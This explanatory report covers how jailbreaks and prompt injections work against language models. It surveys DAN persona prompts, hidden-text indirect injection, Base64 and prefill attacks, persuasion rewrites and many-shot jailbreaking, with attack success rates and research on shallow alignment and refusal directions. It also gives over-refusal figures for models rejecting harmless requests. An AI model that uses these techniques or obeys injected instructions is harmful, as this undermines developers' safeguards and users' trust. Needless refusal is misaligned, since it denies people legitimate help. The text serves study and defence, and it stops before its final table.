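# Jailbreaks and prompt injection: why generative AI systems stay open to them, and what attack success rates show

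## What are jailbreaks and prompt injections?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks on generative AI systems in which an attacker's text gets a large language model to do something its developer meant to prevent. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is text from a less trusted source that a model follows as if it came from a more trusted one, such as a line in an incoming email that an AI assistant follows as if its owner had written it. Users found both in 2022, and every generation of models since has been vulnerable to them.

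### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about the size of a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them. Everything the model can take into account sits in its context window, a single sequence of tokens with a maximum length. The window holds the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages, any documents or web pages the system has fetched, and the part of the reply the model has already written. The model uses this sequence to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

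The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. If x is the prompt and y is a reply of T tokens, then, in the notation of Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*,

p(y | x) = ∏ p(y_t | x, y_<t), for t = 1 to T,

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for the reply's earlier tokens. Suppose a model gives "I" a probability of 0.9 as the first token of its reply, then gives "cannot" 0.8 after "I", and "help" 0.95 after "I cannot". The reply then opens with "I cannot help" with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.68. The other 0.32 covers every other opening. Many of those are refusals in different words, and some may not be refusals.

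The prompt x appears in every factor of the product, so someone who controls part of the prompt can shift the probability of every token in the answer without changing the model.

The program could always pick the most probable next token, which is called greedy decoding, but Russinovich, Salem and colleagues note in *The Price of Intelligence* that applications seldom do this. Applications usually sample, drawing the next token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the least likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more probable tokens. In effect, it raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.99 and 0.01, while a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.75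 and 0.25. At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can produce different replies on different runs.

### Where refusal comes from

Nothing in this loop refuses anything. Developers add refusal afterwards, in several layers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes a typical training pipeline. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of raw internet text, and it picks up harmful abilities along with useful ones. Next, people write examples of ideal answers, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare alternative replies, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. Refusal training is the part of training after pre-training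 that teaches the model to decline certain requests.

Developers who build a product on the model usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language that precede the user's first message. A shop might use one to limit its assistant to questions about the shop. They separate the system prompt from other text with role tags, which label text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. But the system prompt is still text in the context window, and it affects the reply as part of x, just as the user's messages do.

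Many developers also use safety classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that check the main model's inputs or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's version, Constitutional Classifiers, reassesses the answer at each new token and can halt it midway, according to a description from the AI company quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. Ordinary code carries out the halt without involving the language model, but the decision to halt depends on the classifier, which is also a trained model. NIST warns that such detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. All of these measures, along with others such as account monitoring, are usually called *safeguards*.

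A model's own refusals are a learned tendency. A website that sells alcohol can include code that turns away every visitor whose stated birth date is too recent, and no choice of words gets around it. A language model has no such code for harmful requests. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, so that refusals become very likely after requests that resemble the training examples. For other inputs, developers rely on the model to generalize from those examples. Russinovich and colleagues point out that a user's messages, and even the model's own earlier answers, can easily push a conversation outside the range where this training works.

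A model can refuse a harmful request and still have a substantial probability of answering it. Kapoor and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models, and none produced a harmful answer under greedy decoding. They then added up the probability of the other likely replies that a judge model rated harmful. The total was about 0.004 for two of the models and 0.21 for a third, Mistral-7B.

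A learned tendency can still be strong. Models also learn grammar as a tendency, and they rarely make grammatical mistakes. Russinovich and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injection are fundamental to how language models operate and have no simple fix. They may well be right, but the mechanics alone show only that exceptions to refusal are possible, not how rare a developer can make them or how hard an attacker must look to find them.

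### Telling the two attacks apart

Jailbreaks can be harmless, as an early example shows. In December 2022, ChatGPT would decline to give the current date and time because it had no access to either. A user asked it to play a character who could do anything. As Slashdot reported, ChatGPT then gave two answers. In its own voice it said that it could not give the date, and in the character's voice it stated a date and a time to the minute. The persona got the model to answer, but the model still had no access to the date or time.

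Suppose someone asks the assistant in a web browser to summarise a page that contains a line of white text on a white background, telling any AI system that reads it to talk about pirates. The user can't see the line, but the assistant reads it and fills the summary with pirates. This is a prompt injection. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) found in *Not what you've signed up for* that text invisible to the user could steer the Bing Chat sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser this way. In a real case described in the pnote.eu newsletter post *The distractible LLM*, the writer asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to check the grammar of an email draft in French and got a pirate joke, because text inside the draft had led the model to tell one. Putting the draft in quotation marks to separate it from the request did not help.

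Training the model to refuse harmful requests does not address this problem, because a pirate joke is harmless and the model would tell one to a user who asked. The request should have been ignored because it came from text the model was only supposed to check. In a jailbreak, the request clearly comes from the user, and the fault usually lies in its content. An injection can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. Agents normally send emails for their users, but an agent should not send one because a stranger's web page contained an instruction to do so.

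In direct prompt injection, the user types text that overrides instructions with a higher level of trust, such as the system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the text in material that the model reads while working, such as a web page, email or file. NIST notes that the user is the victim in many indirect cases.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap. A user who overrides the system prompt of a shop's chatbot to get a forbidden answer has carried out both a direct prompt injection and a jailbreak. A web page can also contain a jailbreak, if its hidden text gets the model to produce something it would normally refuse.

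Authors disagree about how jailbreaking and prompt injection relate. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. He counts an attack as prompt injection only if an application joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces. Schulhoff (2024), in *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, had counted jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection until an online discussion changed his mind. According to the security company Pillar Security, two widely used security catalogues, OWASP's 2025 list of risks and MITRE ATLAS, do classify jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, instead treat prompt injection as one strategy that jailbreak prompts use.

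This affects how to read headline claims. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, again ranked prompt injection as the biggest LLM risk in August 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as any input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend, which covers most jailbreaks too. The ranking also reflects practitioners' concerns. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, which OWASP attributes to security teams' efforts to stop it.

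The definition of a jailbreak is imprecise because it depends on what the developer meant the model to refuse. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 over a reported jailbreak of Fable 5. According to accounts that Willison collected, testers gave Fable deliberately insecure code. The model declined to review it for security issues but complied when they asked it to fix the code. With some further manual work, the testers turned the output into scripts that test the fixes. Anthropic described this as a potential narrow jailbreak, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, thought the model was working as intended.

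### Early history

Fortune (2023) traces the word "jailbreak" to the ways people got around restrictions on devices like the iPhone to add their own apps.

The term "prompt injection" appeared on Twitter in May 2022 and caught on that September. Riley Goodside had posted examples on Twitter in which OpenAI's GPT-3 was supposed to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained instructions to ignore the model's directions and output a joke phrase, and GPT-3 did so, even when the prompt included a warning about such tricks. A day later, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which a program pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database executes part of the input. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Willison hoped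 for a similar solution for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured how often prompt injection worked. Perez and Ribeiro took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications and inserted short handwritten attacks where the user's text would go. They reported an attack success rate (ASR) for each kind of attack. An ASR is the share of attempts, requests or models, depending on the study, for which a judge (a person, rule or model) decides that an attack worked. Attacks that tried to make the strongest GPT-3 version print a hostile sentence had an ASR of 58.6%, and attacks that tried to extract the application's own prompt had an ASR of 23.6%. The weakest version printed the hostile sentence only 13.8% of the time,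 perhaps because models that follow instructions better also follow an attacker's instructions better. When the target was a harmless sentence, the ASR against the strongest version rose to 70%, so even this first measurement depended on what the testers asked for.

Jailbreaking became a popular pastime a few weeks later. The character who invented a date for ChatGPT was "DAN", or "Do Anything Now", created by a 22-year-old college student. According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the prompt began to fail within days, and users suspected that OpenAI was closing the gaps, though the company declined to comment. Users changed the wording until it worked again and numbered the new versions. DAN 5.0, in February 2023, succeeded by adding an empty threat that ChatGPT would lose points whenever it dropped the character and "cease to exist" at zero.

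Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users had shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 803 accounts. The users behind 28 of them kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. Against the November 2023 version of ChatGPT, about 71% of the prompts the researchers tested had an attack success rate below 10%, which suggests that OpenAI had added a new safeguard. But when the researchers changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the attack success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. Any such safeguard therefore worked much better against known wordings than against close variants of them.

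In all these cases the attacker typed into the model directly. In February 2023, Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker could instead plant instructions in websites, emails or code repositories and wait for a model to fetch them. They called this *indirect prompt injection* and tested it on Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built themselves. They also described how an injection could spread like a computer worm if an email assistant read a message containing the attack and forwarded it to other people. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to letting a computer run untrusted code.

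### Attacks through input only

NIST sorts attackers by what they control. Some can only send messages to a model, and some can alter a document that it will read. Both kinds change only the model's input, and this report is about these input-space attacks. They include attacks that use a copy of a model's weights to search for effective wording, as long as the weights don't change. The report does not cover poisoning the training data or fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples the attacker chooses), which require deeper access.

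Excluding fine-tuning and poisoning matters when comparing attack success rates (ASRs). Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusal behaviour, after which the model may answer harmful requests put in plain words. A high ASR then shows how easily someone with access to the weights can undo refusal training, but reveals little about how well that training withstands clever phrasing. Poisoning is easier to mistake for an input attack because it can plant a trigger word that later acts as a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works for most harmful requests in a domain. Someone who saw only the prompts would record a one-word attack, but it would not work on a model with clean training data. A developer can also keep a model's weights private and offer no fine-tuning, but a chatbot has to accept text from its users.

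## Why does training a model to refuse leave ways around the refusal?

Refusal training makes a model less likely to use its harmful abilities but mostly leaves those abilities in place. Explaining jailbreaks therefore requires explaining why the training works on some inputs and not on others.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Most later explanations build on two failure modes that Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed in *Jailbroken* (2023).

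One reason is known as *competing objectives*. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets refusal against the other two. Suppose a bookshop trains its assistant never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A customer asks for the ending, and also asks the assistant to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The phrase is harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions, so the assistant writes it. In the text the assistant learned from, someone who has just cheerfully agreed to tell a story seldom refuses in the next sentence, so the most likely continuation is now the ending.

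*Mismatched generalization* happens when a model learned in pre-training to understand a kind of input that its refusal examples don't cover. Suppose all of the bookshop's refusal examples are in ordinary English, and the customer asks the question in Morse code. The assistant saw enough Morse code in pre-training to understand the question, but it has never seen an example of refusing a question written that way, so it gives the ending. This can happen without any conflict between objectives, because nothing in the input makes a refusal likely.

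Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including two controls, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests from the two companies' own safety testing. The best evidence for competing objectives comes from the controls, each of which changed one feature of an attack and kept the rest. GPT-4 answered 7 of the 32 requests when told to begin with an agreeable opening, and 2 when told to begin with a neutral greeting. It answered 8 when forbidden to use the usual wording of refusals, and none when those rules were reversed. Neither opening worked on Claude, so the comparison of openings supports the idea only for GPT-4.

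One test of mismatched generalization used requests written in Base64, a standard encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of them. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of the input, so the more capable model was easier to attack this way. Across all the attacks tested, at least one worked on each of the 32 requests for each model. Both models date from early 2023, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

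Wei and colleagues concluded that scale alone would fix neither problem. Larger models acquire more abilities that refusal training has to cover. They argued that competing objectives come from the training objective itself. The objective published for InstructGPT, on which GPT-4 was based, penalizes drifting too far from the pre-trained model, so it trades safety against pre-training by design.

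Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) still sort attacks by these two categories in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) extends the second category, hypothesizing that techniques a model resists individually can succeed together because the combination is further from the training examples. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the account a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues could not see inside GPT-4 or Claude, and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Researchers have since used open models to look more closely.

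### Shallow alignment

Refusals tend to start the same way. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful instructions, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, their paper on the work (ICLR 2025), argues that a model's safety depends mostly on these openings.

The researchers first tested base models, which have had pre-training but no refusal training. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let it continue, the figure fell to 2.1%. For Google's Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models have already learned how to continue a refusal once it has begun, so refusal training could succeed just by making the model produce the first few words.

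To find out whether trained models rely on this shortcut, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers and compared, token by token, what the trained model and its base version predicted next. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = ∑ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that. Some way into a harmful answer, the trained model predicted nearly what the base model would.

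Training can make a model look safe by lowering only the probability of a harmful answer's first token, because the probability of the whole answer is a product. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.5 and the rest of the answer, given that token, has a probability of 0.8. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.4. If training cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and doesn't change the rest, the whole answer's probability falls to 0.0008. But an attacker who gets the first token written by some other means will still get the rest with a probability of 0.8.

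Qi and colleagues call this *shallow safety alignment* and trace it to the training data. People who write example answers for training do not write replies that start to comply and then refuse. In RLHF, the developer scores the model's own replies, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a half-finished harmful answer for training to penalize.

Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests with refusals. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and half the time it came after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's other behaviour. Attack success rates on the same set of harmful instructions fell for every attack they tried:

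| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized string added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling under varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model did slightly worse on ordinary requests, where its win rate against an older OpenAI model in a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its resistance improved most against attacks that supply the start of the answer, which the new examples imitate. The optimized strings, which act through the request, still succeeded half as often as before.

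*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before it responds. The divergence from the untrained model then spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the model's turn partway through a harmful answer. The later the insertion, the more clearly the model's internal state at that point separated harmful text from harmless text. Evidently, a model's internal state can distinguish harmful text even as the model continues to write it, so shallowness describes how the model acts on that information.

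### Refusal as a direction inside the model

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. The list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers often find that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. To look for a refusal direction, they average the activations over a set of harmful requests, do the same for a set of harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first.

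Arditi and colleagues (2024, summarized in *Minionese*, 2026) found that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in 13 open chat models. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If x is the activation and r the direction, scaled to length 1, removal replaces x with x − (x·r)r. With x = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4), so the model loses the information in the first coordinate and keeps the rest. Removal requires access to the model's internals, so it is not an input-space attack. The finding suggests that the effects of a large amount of safety training can end up in a small part of the model.

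The single direction was an oversimplification. In the ICML paper *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used optimization to search for directions that control refusal and found cones of them. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights, and nearly any mixture in the cones they found controls refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, though more of the sampled directions worked poorly in the higher dimensions.

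Perpendicular directions can still interact, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test: removing one direction must leave the strength of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together unlocked more harmful answers, and removing four or more unlocked more than removing the original single direction. An attacker can also weaken at least one of these directions through text. Suffixes optimized to do this produced a jailbreak 36% of the time. The researchers caution that they optimized every direction towards the same target replies, so the mechanisms may be less distinct than they look. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) instead describes refusal as a region of closely related directions, which don't have to be perpendicular.

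In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions differed, and a few pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect: the model refused more harmful requests and more harmless ones. This helps to explain why one direction had seemed to be enough. The differences were clearer when a direction was removed. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in the other categories.

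Researchers have also distinguished a model's recognition of harm from its decision to refuse. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the instruction and a different one for refusal at the tokens just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal direction while the model still represented the request as harmful. Zhang and colleagues report a related pattern, in which jailbreak prompts lie close to plainly harmful requests in early layers and drift towards harmless ones in later layers. Because their method tracks a prompt's nearest neighbours, it does not show whether the drift reflects a fading refusal signal or a fading recognition of harm.

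### Refusal-escape directions

If recognizing harm and refusing are separate in a model, some changes to a prompt might affect only the refusal. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) develops this idea into a mathematical theory.

They treat a prompt X as a grid of numbers with one row per token, and the rewriting of a refused prompt into a successful jailbreak as a smooth path through the space of such grids. They assume that each point on the path has a harm subspace U, the set of directions in which a small change to the input alters the model's estimate of how harmful the request is. Changes perpendicular to U don't alter that estimate. They also choose a direction Y in the model's final activations that tracks whether the model is about to answer or refuse. From Y, they work backwards through the network to find G, the change to the input that would push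 the model most strongly towards answering. A refusal-escape direction R is G minus the part that lies in U.

A sketch with two numbers makes this easier to see. Let *a* be how harmful the model takes a request to be, and let *b* be something with no bearing on harm, such as how formal the wording is. Suppose the signal for answering is

s = 1 − 2a + 0.5b,

and the model answers when s is above zero. A harmful request with a = 1 and b = 0 gives s = −1, so the model refuses. The harm subspace is the *a* axis. The signal changes by −2 per unit of *a* and by 0.5 per unit of *b*, so G = (−2, 0.5). Taking away the part along *a* leaves R = (0, 0.5). Now raise *b* to 3. The signal becomes 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, and the model answers, although its reading of harm is still exactly 1. If refusal depended on harm alone, the coefficient of *b* would be zero and there would be no escape direction.

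Chen and colleagues then prove that R splits exactly into contributions from different parts of the network. Suppose the 0.5 in the sketch arises in two places. A layer that passes *a* along mixes in a little of *b*, delivering a − 0.1b. The output stage multiplies this by −2, which contributes 0.2 per unit of *b*. The output stage also responds to *b* directly, with a coefficient of 0.3. Contributions like the 0.2 are *leakage*, because they travel through the channel that carries the reading of harm. The 0.3 is the *terminal source*, a side channel that bypasses the reading. In a real model,

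R = S₀ + S₁ + … + S_T,

where S₀ to S_(T−1) are the leakage contributions of the successive blocks of the network, traced back to the input, and S_T is the terminal one. The equation follows from the chain rule of calculus, so it holds for any differentiable model once someone has fixed U and Y. It locates an escape direction without showing that one is large.

The theory's main claim is that getting rid of these directions can make the model's ordinary answers worse. Three of the sources have no adjustable setting that turns them off: the steps that rescale activations, the connections that add a layer's input to its output, and the terminal source. The attention and feed-forward modules, which do most of the model's computation, have to cancel them while also producing the model's ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues assume that the functions involved are real-analytic, meaning so smooth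 that a function's values on any small region determine its values throughout a connected domain. For example, two polynomials that agree on the interval from 0 to 1 agree everywhere. So if perfect cancellation around harmful prompts requires one such function, and good answers to harmless prompts require a different one, no setting of the weights provides both.

This trade-off between safety and usefulness holds only under demanding conditions. The harmful and harmless prompts must lie in one connected region where the smoothness assumption holds. The two functions must differ, which Chen and colleagues think likely but do not prove for every model. The theorem also treats harm locally, covering only small changes and their linear effects. Most importantly, it concerns exact elimination. If training cut the coefficient of *b* in the sketch from 0.5 to 0.01, an attacker would need *b* above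 100 to get an answer, and there may be no such real prompt. Chen and colleagues accept that partial suppression may be enough in practice.

The experiments used 100 pairs of a refused prompt and its successful jailbreak for each combination of five open models and five published attacks. Adding blank placeholder tokens to a harmful prompt stopped contributions from cancelling out, and an escape direction appeared. Along the path from refused prompt to jailbreak, the escape direction accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering, and the terminal source contributed most consistently. On many paths, the model gave a harmful answer within the first 5% of the path.

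These results illustrate the theory more than they test it. Chen and colleagues defined the harm subspace as the direction to which the answering signal was most sensitive at the original prompt, rather than measuring it independently, so the escape direction is zero there by construction. They kept that direction fixed along the whole path. In a space of many thousands of dimensions, most of any later change in sensitivity would fall outside a single fixed direction and so count as escape. They leave comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewrites to future work, along with a test of whether suppressing escape directions prevents jailbreaks.

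### Is the fault in the architecture or in the training?

The evidence links particular gaps in refusal mostly to current training methods. The case that the architecture guarantees some gaps is weaker and rests largely on Chen and colleagues' theorem. Nearly every current language model has rescaling steps and additive connections, and further training does not remove them. But the theorem does not establish how small the gaps can become, and Chen and colleagues recommend that developers try to suppress the terminal source, which was the most prominent source in the experiments.

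Qi and colleagues' remedy is direct evidence for the other side, since a few hundred examples changed how deep refusal went without changing the model's architecture. Zhang and colleagues' detector also supports that side. Using only the activations of Llama-2-7B, it caught 95% of jailbreak prompts while wrongly flagging 2% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. The model therefore contained the information needed to tell them apart, but its own refusals did not make full use of it. Attackers who knew how the detector worked reduced its catch rate to 85% on another model, Vicuna-7B.

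Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is the opposite error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. In *Jailbroken*, Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request wrapped in role-play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but it also refused a harmless request wrapped the same way. Refusal in these cases seems to depend on the form of a request as well as its content. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) connects this to the refusal direction. In eight models, inserting text with harm-related wording raised the refusal rate, and subtracting the refusal direction undid 41% to 92% of the rise. Subtracting random directions had almost no effect.

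A model that refuses requests based on how they look can answer harmful ones and reject harmless ones, and simply making it more cautious reduces the first error but increases the second. The severity of this tradeoff depends heavily on the model. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, collected more than 10,000 prompts meant to be harmless, arranged in groups of paraphrases. Llama 2 13B rejected 62.2% of them, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B rejected 1.9%. Models often accepted one wording and rejected another with the same meaning. Llama and Qwen are both transformers of broadly similar design, so the gap between them must come largely from training. However, automated filters decided which prompts counted as harmless, admitting only those with middling risk scores, and the figures don't show whether Qwen also answers harmful requests more often.

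Evidence from inside a single model is mixed on whether the trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals is fixed. The 11 directions that Joad and colleagues added all gave about the same trade-off, which suggests that it is. Wollschläger and colleagues improved the trade-off, but did not remove it, by optimizing the direction. At any given rate of mistaken refusals, the model then refused more of the harmful requests.

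Training can make a model much harder to jailbreak on average but still leave it poorly protected against some requests. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, attacked models with many randomly perturbed copies of each harmful request and estimated a barrier E for each request, where a single attempt succeeds with probability e^(−E). The average barrier was 0.72 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and 4.40 for the version trained to follow instructions, equivalent to success rates of about 49% and 1.2%. But the standard deviation between requests also grew, from 0.32 to 1.76. A request two standard deviations below the trained model's average has a barrier of only 0.88, so an attempt would succeed about 41% of the time, almost as often as on the base model. The comparison is rough because Biroli tuned the strength of the perturbations separately for each model, and the formula assumes that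 every request has some chance of succeeding.

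## Why do role-play, false authority and long conversations work?

Some jailbreaks leave a harmful request readable but change its context, for example by presenting it as part of a story or as a routine question from a professional. Competing objectives partly explain why this works, since developers also train models to play along with stories and to give users the benefit of the doubt.

The rest comes from how models predict text. In the text a model learns from, what follows a question depends on who is asking and whom they are asking, and the model has to infer both from its context window. Roughly, its prediction is an average over the possible situations s:

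p(answer | x) = ∑ p(s | x) p(answer | s, x).

Suppose the bookshop assistant that must not reveal the ending of a detective novel does so 1% of the time when the text looks like customer service, and 90% of the time when it looks like a story in which someone gives the ending away. If a plain question has a 0.02 probability of looking like such a story, the assistant reveals the ending about 3% of the time (0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.9). Framing the same question so that this probability rises to 0.7 raises that rate to about 63%. This is a simplification, since a real model may not represent the two situations separately.

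### Personas and fiction

In a persona prompt, the user tells the model to speak as a character who ignores the usual rules. The model predicts that character's next line, and such a character rarely refuses to answer. Asking for fiction has a similar effect, because characters in novels and scripts often explain things that an assistant would refuse to explain.

Shen and colleagues grouped the prompts they had collected by similarity of wording and tested five from each of the 11 main groups, including the original DAN group. They combined these with 390 questions on topics that OpenAI's policies restricted, and counted a success only if the reply answered the question. GPT-3.5 did so 68.5% of the time on average. But it also answered 41.0% of the time without a jailbreak, because it rarely refused questions on some of the topics, such as political lobbying. The effect of jailbreaking is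 clearer for questions about illegal activity, which GPT-3.5 answered 5.3% of the time when asked plainly and 51.7% with a jailbreak prompt.

OpenAI's November 2023 update cut the average attack success rate from 68.5% to 10.3%. The updated model refused even harmless questions like "what is 1 + 1?" when they came with one of the blocked prompts. It was probably reacting to the prompts themselves rather than to harmful content, which would explain why rewording them helped attacks succeed. Blocking role-play in general would also have blocked ordinary requests to play a character in a game or story, because most of the jailbreak prompts were close to these in meaning.

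Fixed persona prompts now rarely work on the best-defended models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, combined 7,826 harmful requests with six fixed disguises, including a DAN-style persona and one resembling an encyclopedia article. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the reply harmful. Of 46,956 attempts on each model, 80 succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Claude Fable 5. Even if the DAN-style persona accounted for all 80 successes on Opus 4.8, it would have worked in about 1% of its 7,826 attempts. These figures don't cover new personas that an attacker writes for a particular model.

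### False authority and persuasion

A claim of expertise changes who seems to be asking. In the text a model is trained on, a pharmacist who asks a colleague about a dangerous dose usually gets an answer, and the model cannot check whether the user is a pharmacist. Other prompts claim permission, for example by stating that a developer mode has switched off the rules.

Persuasion can also work without any claim about identity. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) attributes this to training on human dialogue, from which models absorb patterns of social influence. This is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, point out that the word "persuasion" appears more than 1.5 million times in one widely used training set, but that count doesn't show that models have learned to give in to persuasion.

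Their experiments provide better evidence that persuasion works. They drew 40 techniques from social science and trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using each one. In a first test, GPT-3.5 refused all 42 requests when they were worded plainly. Logical arguments and appeals to authority got harmful answers more than 60% of the time in some categories, while threats were generally less effective.

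The main test used 50 requests. GPT-4 judged the replies, and only those with the highest harm score counted as successes. Each trial went through the 40 techniques until one worked, so ten trials allowed up to 400 attempts at each request. Within ten trials, the attack succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 7B, 94% to GPT-3.5 and 92% to GPT-4. Three trials produced no successes against Claude 1 and Claude 2. The attack needed fewer trials to succeed against GPT-4 than against GPT-3.5. Zeng and colleagues suggest this is because more capable models understand persuasion better. The Claude results suggest that a developer can train a capable model to resist persuasion.

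Some defences randomly delete or alter parts of a prompt, which can ruin an attack that depends on an exact string. They only reduced the success rate on GPT-4 to 80–86%, presumably because an argument still makes sense after a few changes.

More recent models resist a single persuasive rewrite much better, but progress has not been steady. Franco measured success rates of 3.00% on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on the newer Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may account for some of the increase over Fable 5. On requests involving psychological manipulation, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 45.6%. None of these figures is comparable with the 92% for GPT-4, because that test allowed hundreds of attempts.

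### Many fabricated examples

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. This is called in-context learning. For example, after several English sentences paired with French translations, the most likely text to follow another English sentence is its translation. In *many-shot jailbreaking*, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then puts the real question at the end, so that answering it would continue the pattern.

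In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) tested this on Claude 2.0 with requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods, using a refusal classifier to judge the responses. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. In a separate test, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B express malign personality traits. A varied mix of examples on other topics worked about as well as examples that matched the final question, so an attacker does not need to know anything about the subject. Examples from a single unrelated topic failed.

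The effect follows a power law. If P is the probability of a harmful reply after n examples, then on average

−log P = C n^(−α) + K,

where C sets how unlikely the reply is at the start, α sets how quickly further examples help, and K limits how likely the reply can become. The table shows made-up values, with α = 0.5 and K = 0:

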